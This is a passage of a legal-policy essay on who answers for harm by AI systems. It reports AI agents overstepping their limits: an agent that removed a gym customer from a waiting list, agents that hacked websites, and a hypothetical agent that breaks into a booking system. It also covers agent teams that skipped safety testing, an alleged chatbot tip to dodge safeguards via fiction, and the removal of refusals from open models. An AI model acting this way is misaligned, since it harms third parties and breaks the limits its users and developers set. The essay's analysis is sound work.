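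The table leaves out the rulings on false statements because they come from trial courts or are still open to appeal. If Germany's highest civil court confirms that companies are responsible for what their AI writes, it will probably do so under a civil code that took effect in 1900. Most of the statutes also adapt older rules, as we would expect from Gutierrez's count. SB 53 changes those rules the most, since no earlier reporting law required a company to tell the government that it had been deceived by its own product.

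## Who answers for harm by an AI agent that nobody ordered?

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that fails to report a dangerous loss of control over its AI, but it gives an injured stranger no claim for compensation. The stranger has to base any claim on older law.

A small Australian case shows how hard it may be to decide who answers for such harm. In 2026 a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his AI agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, whether it could move him to the top. According to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), the agent removed the first customer on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo this, but it could not, and the customer could only rejoin at the back. Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) points out that Andrew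 had never asked it to remove anyone. Lawyers thought it unclear whether Andrew, the AI's developer or the maker of the booking software would be liable under Australian law.

Judges cannot settle the law on harm by AI agents until somebody sues. That is unlikely when the harm is minor, but agents have done worse. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their models, some still being tested, hacked government websites and other companies' systems. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported that the head of Hugging Face, one of the affected companies, wanted some way to hold the AI companies accountable but said Hugging Face would not sue for now.

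### A cancelled repair

Suppose Maria, in the United States, asks an AI agent to get her the earliest possible visit from a refrigerator technician. The agent's deployer built it on another company's model. The agent gets into the repair firm's booking system and cancels a visit to Tom, a caterer, so that Maria can have his slot. Tom's cold room fails overnight and $8,000 of food spoils. Both AI companies had tested the agent as well as anyone in the industry knows how and instructed it to stay out of other people's systems. Maria did not know what it was doing.

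To win a **negligence** claim, Tom would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused his loss. His claim against Maria fails because few customers would expect a request for an appointment to end in a break-in. He has a stronger case on foreseeability against the companies. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what an agent will do, but negligence usually requires only that they could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. Hacking by agents could become easier to call foreseeable if it becomes more common, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Tom would still have to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken, and these companies had taken all the known ones.

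Someone harmed by an AI agent might ask the judge to infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's software. But the inference depends on such accidents being rare when everyone is careful. If agents sometimes break into systems however carefully companies build them, a break-in is weak evidence of carelessness. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

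**Agency law.** An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. If Maria had sent a human employee on this errand, and he had cancelled Tom's visit to finish it sooner, Tom could probably have sued them both. But Maria would have been liable for the employee's wrong, and software cannot legally commit a wrong. The law firm FKKS predicts in *Agentic AI Part II* that courts will not treat AI agents, which cannot pay damages or appear in court, as independent legal actors.

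An employer's liability also depends on control over how the employee works. Maria chose the errand but not the method, and the two companies that shaped the agent's methods knew nothing about the errand. The scholars Gervais and Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person, according to a summary of their paper by the law firm Jones Walker. A court that accepted this would still have to choose between Maria, the deployer and the developer.

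Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and Tom would also have to prove a defect. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, the defect is easy to prove because the other cars show what the brake should have been like. Every copy of the agent is the same, so Tom would have to argue that the design itself was defective, and many states would require him to show that a safer design was feasible. To show that, he would again need to identify a precaution, which he could not do.

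**Computer crime.** The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Maria intended to get her refrigerator repaired, and the companies had told the agent not to do what it did. Victims can also sue under the Act, but only someone who has violated it, so the lack of intent defeats that claim too. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

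Tom could seek compensation from the repair firm, because it missed its appointment and the agent got in through its software. But if the firm's security was reasonable and its terms exclude losses from missed visits, he bears the $8,000 loss himself unless he has insurance.

Real cases will often be easier for the victim, because the hypothetical assumes that nobody was careless. Tom's lawyers would ask for the companies' records and might find that the deployer had ignored earlier break-ins. More than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios.

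### Europe's new product rules

EU law will remove some of the difficulties Tom faces, but it probably will not help Tom himself. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which the original 1985 directive did not clearly do. A person who suffers harm does not need to prove carelessness or to have bought or used the product.

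The claimant must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. The court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely.

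An agent that breaks into strangers' systems probably falls short of what people are entitled to expect. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A family whose freezer failed could claim, but a European caterer whose stock spoiled for the same reason could not. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers may often use this defence, although each published incident makes it harder to argue.

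The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It covered claims based on fault, including those brought by businesses. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the directive would in some cases have let the court presume that the breach caused the AI's behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters to people who can prove carelessness but cannot trace its effects through a model. The directive would not have helped Tom, who has no carelessness to prove.

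### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Later that month AI executives signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and fix any harm. None of this gave injured people a claim they could enforce in court. The policy therefore relies on existing liability law, which is weakest when nobody intended the harm and nobody can be proved careless.

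Republican Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on the problem on 30 September. He compared agents to other products and said that people who recklessly make them should be responsible if the agents shut down a bank or crash a hospital's emergency room. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack.

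The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to reach many cases, but he also recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The table applies these ideas, and an earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, to the spoiled food.

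| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Tom's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Its AI counts as a product, and carelessness or a defect caused harm | Poor, since he can prove neither |
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, 2026 | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking it should have expected | Poor, since the safeguards were reasonable |
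| Ohm's strict liability, 2026 | Its agent's cyberattack caused serious injury or death | None, since he lost only food |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, 2026 | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Good |

The two Senate bills would mainly help victims of careless companies. That could still be a large group, and a criminal penalty may influence executives more than an occasional damages award would. But only Trahan's draft would clearly make someone else bear Tom's loss.

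### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) identifies two faults in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, only in limited circumstances. He proposes strict liability and broader punitive damages.

Strict liability already applies to some activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. Someone who keeps a tiger pays if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage met every standard. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares advanced AI to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite.

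The rule also affects what companies do before any harm occurs. Under negligence, a developer that has taken every precaution a court would expect gains little from looking for more. If it must pay for break-ins regardless, it has a reason to invent better safeguards, or to delay releasing an agent it cannot yet control. The developer usually knows better than a judge which of these would work. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. This resembles Calabresi's argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Lior's view is less convincing when a deployer has removed the developer's safeguards from a freely available model.

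Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that human and machine contributions to an agent's work are often impossible to separate, so courts should stop trying. They would replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation, organised by company or by industry.

Weil's second change deals with harms too large for anyone to pay for. A company with $10 billion in assets and insurance loses everything whether its AI causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Courts could give it one by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that might easily have been catastrophes.

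With invented figures, the calculation works like this:

1. A model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected cost is $10 million.
2. About ten smaller accidents arising from the same danger are likely to reach court.
3. Each judgment adds $1 million in punitive damages, and the company faces the full $10 million.

Judges normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that state courts could drop this requirement for uninsurable risks without waiting for legislators. Setting the right award would be harder, because the amount would depend on a jury's guess at the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

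According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, other changes would need a statute, such as requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and paying part of any punitive damages into a safety fund.

### Objections

Critics say that more liability would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier worried that differing state liability rules would especially hurt small developers. He also thought it too early to rely on tort law, because norms for AI are still forming, and he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) objected in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium risked leaving a vacuum.

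Frazier's point about unsettled norms is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. A judge cannot find a company negligent until there is a standard of reasonable care, but can hold it strictly liable without one. His point about small developers is stronger, because a judgment that a large company can easily pay could bankrupt a start-up.

Someone has to bear Tom's loss whether or not developers are strictly liable. But developers do not receive all the benefits of their products, so making them pay for all the harm could leave the public with fewer useful agents. Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

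Harm by AI agents is also hard to insure. Douglas notes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, written for the insurance trade, that models fail in unpredictable ways, which makes it hard to establish foreseeable harm or a clear cause. Strict liability would remove the dispute about foreseeability but not about cause. Insurers would also have to price a risk with little history, in which a single flaw could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day. If insurers refused to sell cover, making insurance compulsory would in effect ban the agents. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) therefore recommends strict liability for only some AI harms and compulsory insurance for only certain uses.

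ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two alternatives. Legislators could give companies immunity in return for outside audits and greater openness, which might prevent some accidents but would leave Tom with nothing. Or they could set up a no-fault compensation scheme, which would pay him quickly. But companies with riskier agents would have less reason to make them safer unless those companies paid more into the scheme.

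The last objection is that ordinary tort law will be enough. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. He may well be right about most accidents. The standard of reasonable care should also rise as safeguards improve, and a precaution that nobody had thought of in 2026 may be routine a few years later. Fewer victims would then be unable to prove carelessness, but this would not help people harmed earlier, in the accidents that led the industry to adopt those precautions.

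### When several agents share a task

Negligence is even harder to locate when several agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in teams. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and none had a hostile goal.

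One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set contained 28 sepsis patients out of 100, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to miss.

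Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But greater capability did not always make teams worse. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

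Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to 4 points.

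The findings on remedies are more useful to lawyers. On the sepsis task, reviewing one another's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. A similar combination worked best in a separate test on consulting proposals, where the lead was responsible for ethics.

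The evidence has limits. All the models were Anthropic's Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or ignored a problem. The researchers designed the programming tasks so that safety and cost would conflict. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Even so, the study could help a future plaintiff. If one company deploys the whole team of agents, the victim can sue that company without working out which agent failed. The company will find it harder to call the harm unforeseeable now that researchers have described it, and a court could ask why the company had not appointed a safety lead.

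That argument weakens when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose Maria's agent had merely asked for an urgent visit, and the repair firm's agent had cancelled Tom's visit to make room. Each agent might have acted sensibly on the information it had, and neither company could have put a safety lead in charge of both. Courts can sometimes make each of several careless companies liable for the whole loss, but Tom would first have to show that they had been careless.

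## Which duties to warn, monitor and correct still have no owner?

Compensation cannot undo some of the harms that people expect AI companies to prevent. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families argue that OpenAI should have told the police about her when it banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the attack.

### What OpenAI knew

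The facts about the ban are mostly undisputed, since they come from the company. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said its software detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Employees then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account without contacting the police. Employees had debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

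Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) counted 27 wounded.

Global News reported that OpenAI had relaxed its test for contacting the police some months before writing the letter. Its current policy, set out in *Our commitment to community safety*, allows for dangerous users who never mention a target, a method or a date. According to The Logic, the company said it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry".

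What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar is less certain. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A second article, in November, relied on unnamed sources. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except conversations about making weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Outsiders may then be able to check some of the allegations.

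The logs matter because, under tort law, someone who learns that a stranger is planning violence usually has no duty to warn anyone, while someone who advises the attacker may well be liable. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan the attack, OpenAI might be liable for its product's output, and the court might never need to decide whether the company also had a duty to warn.

### No rule to break

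In April, families filed seven lawsuits in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and survivors filed 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). The April suits accuse OpenAI of, among other things, failing to warn the authorities and aiding and abetting the shooting (The Canadian Press, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting*, 2026). British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

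OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' cases. It argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and much of the evidence about causation are in British Columbia, where the California court cannot compel them (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Causation could be hard for the plaintiffs to prove wherever the trial takes place, because even if OpenAI owed them a warning, they would have to show that the police would probably have prevented an attack that was still eight months away.

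Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The B.C. government (2026) welcomed the bill but complained that it set no national threshold for reporting credible threats. In September B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported. Four days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

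In June 2025, the duty to warn the police had no owner, because no statute in Canada or the United States clearly specified who had to give the warning, what would trigger it or who would enforce it. OpenAI had its own rule, but the company also chose the threshold, applied the rule in private and could change it at will. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that the duty should be enforceable because what companies do falls short of such promises.

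American law may allow a warning without requiring one. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops communication services from disclosing the contents of messages, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. The Act lets a company disclose them in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026) describes Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell's argument that a prompt counts as a communication even though no other person receives it. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

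### Therapists and child-abuse images

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her that October.

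In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person or calling the police. People usually have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

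The exception stayed narrow. In 1980 the same court considered a claim against a county that had released a boy who said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and who did so after his release. The court rejected the claim because it saw no duty to warn when a threat was not aimed at an identifiable person. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

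Under California law, the Tumbler Ridge families would probably need a court to extend *Tarasoff* both from therapists to a software company and from an identifiable victim to whoever was at a school that day. The first extension is easier to defend now that many people confide in chatbots as they might in a therapist. But a therapist knows the patient and has been trained to judge whether a threat is serious, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the transcript.

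A second model is the American rule on images of child sexual abuse. Since 1998 federal law has required online services to report apparent abuse material to a national clearing house when they become aware of it. A very large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. This duty passes the ownership test, but services do not have to search for the images.

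One reason for that limit is constitutional. If the government forced companies to search users' files, courts could treat the companies as government agents, and defendants could then use the Fourth Amendment to exclude the evidence. But the limit weakens the rule, because a company that doesn't search users' files has little to report.

Threats are also harder to recognise than abuse images. Those images are illegal wherever they appear, and software can often match them against a list of known files. A conversation about shooting people in a classroom might be a plan, a novel or a frightened student's question. Even so, the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear whether a chatbot company counts as a host.

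### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year after discussing it with the chatbot. Software flags 99 per cent of these attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. Despite its low error rates, the software flags about 100,000 harmless people along with 99 attackers. Human reviewers then decide whom to report. These figures and those in the table are invented.

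| | Cautious reviewers | Readier reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged attackers reported | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Share of harmless people reported, after a flag | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Attackers reported to the police | 79 | 94 |
| Harmless people reported to the police | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports that concern a real attacker | About 1 in 14 | About 1 in 107 |

Reviewers who report more readily find 15 more attackers but also report 9,000 more harmless people. Police could probably investigate the reports if one in 14 were useful. At one in 107, they might start to treat the reports as a formality and miss some of the 15 extra attackers. Real rates could be much better or worse, but there are so many harmless users that even a small error rate produces a great many false reports.

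### Is the duty worth having?

A false report may send armed police to the home of a crime writer or a depressed teenager. Other users also learn from it that their conversations are not private. Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer threats to the police. The company does not automatically refer suicidal users, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

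A duty to warn may deter some people from seeking help. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided patients who worried them. This is a single study, and homicide rates differ between states for many reasons, but it should make legislators less sure that a duty to warn saves lives.

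The argument for a duty is that companies already read the conversations. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. A common threshold would also stop a company from attracting customers by promising never to call the police.

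On balance, a narrow duty to report what human reviewers have already found seems defensible, especially if it protects honest mistakes and makes companies publish how many people they refer. But because the duty depends on what a company knows, it gives companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers. It also might have changed nothing in this case, because OpenAI's reviewers did look at the account and judged that it fell short of an imminent threat. A law that required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would have needed a lower threshold than the company's own, which would also have led to more false reports.

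The Canadian government has so far relied mainly on persuasion. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked OpenAI to re-examine conversations it had flagged over the previous year and asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new procedures, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI could lawfully have refused to re-examine the conversations.

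### Misuse of openly released models

None of these duties would have helped if Van Rootselaar had been running a chatbot on her own computer. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy. The developer cannot then read conversations with those copies, close an account or recall the model. Users can also retrain their copies to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Several organisations could do part of the monitoring. Developers can test how easily users could remove a model's safeguards before releasing it, and look for altered versions after release. Websites that host models can see what people upload and how often others download it. Companies that rent out computing power know who their customers are, but usually not what those customers are doing with it. None of these organisations can see how someone uses a small model on a home computer.

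Existing law places enforceable duties on the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 also applies to open models above its computing threshold. But developers can report only the incidents they learn about, and they usually can't see how others are using their open models, so they may learn of an incident only from news reports.

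In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency suggested a different owner, the government itself. It advised against restricting open models at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, test the models and be ready to act. A public body could notice a trend that no single company would see, such as a modified model turning up in several fraud cases. It would be little use against a lone attacker, because finding that person would mean searching private computers without a specific reason for suspicion, which very few people would accept.

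### False statements inside a model

The GDPR already assigns the duty to correct false personal data in the EU, but it is hard to decide what a developer must do when the data is inside a model. A clerk can correct a person's date of birth in a database because it is stored in one place. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, and engineers generally cannot find the few that make it give the wrong date.

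Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but gave his home town and number of children correctly. Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 with help from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to fix it.

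A developer has several options, and each has drawbacks:

- Retraining the model without the offending text is very expensive, and may achieve nothing if the model invented the claim.
- A filter can block statements about a person. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when asked about certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. Such a filter also blocks true statements, and affects other people with the same name.
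- Engineers can train a model to forget something, which researchers call "machine unlearning". Other researchers have often managed to recover the supposedly forgotten material.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that it does not, and that people can therefore legally demand changes to a model's answers but not to the model itself. That December, the EU's board of data protection regulators decided that it depends on the model. The board added that a regulator could order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

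Hamburg's approach is a kind of delisting for chatbots. It would probably be enough for someone in Holmen's position, as long as the developer kept the filter working. The approach fails for openly released models because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

Americans have no general federal right to correct a model's output about them. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to make clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system, but the law mostly excludes publicly available information, which chatbots are mainly trained on. An American in Holmen's position could sue for libel, as Mark Walters did without success.

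### Small harms that nobody counts

California requires leading developers to report certain grave incidents, but no one has a general duty to collect reports of ordinary harm. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription software, and found that about one per cent of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. Suppose a clinic uses similar software for medical notes, and it adds a drug the doctor never mentioned. If a nurse catches the error, the clinic will probably correct the note and tell nobody, so a hundred clinics could correct similar errors without anyone noticing a pattern.

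The clinic is best placed to see harm from note-taking software, the software company could compare clinics, and a regulator could compare companies. Regulators already collect reports of harm in some industries. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices, and carmakers must report certain crashes involving automated driving. But note-taking software often does not count as a medical device, and then the device reporting rule does not cover it.

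The EU's AI Act will be broader. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Even once the duty takes effect, it would usually not cover a wrong answer from an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

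Volunteers have partly filled the gap. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020, largely from news stories, so it would probably include the clinic's invented drug only if a journalist reported it. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the government to set up an official system for reporting AI incidents.

Aviation has a tested system for reporting errors. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. A clinic might likewise report more errors if doing so protected it. However, reports alone cannot show how often a product fails, since a widely used product will attract more complaints than a rarely used one. Someone would also have to collect data on how much people use each product.

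### The missing parts

The table adds one responsibility from the law on AI agents, compensating a third party who is harmed even though every company involved was careful. The GDPR's duty to correct personal data differs from the others because it has a duty-holder, a trigger and an enforcer, but no agreed description of the task. The duty to keep a radio watch on ships did not have this problem, since everyone understood that it meant staying awake to listen.

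| Responsibility | Who could perform it | What the law already requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the police about a dangerous chatbot user, Canada and US | The chatbot company | Nothing clear, though courts may find a duty of care | A duty-holder, a trigger and an enforcer |
| Watching for misuse of open models | Developers, hosting sites, computing companies, governments | The largest developers report serious incidents they learn of | A trigger that the duty-holder can see |
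| Correcting false personal data in a model, EU | The developer | Correction on request | Agreement on what counts as correction |
| The same task, US | The developer | Limited rights under some state laws | A federal duty and someone to enforce it |
| Collecting reports of ordinary harm | Deployers, developers, regulators | Reports in some industries, and later for high-risk systems in the EU | A duty-holder elsewhere, and a body to receive the reports |
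| Paying a stranger harmed by an AI agent when every company was careful, US | The developer or deployer | Payment only if the victim proves carelessness or a defect | A duty-holder |
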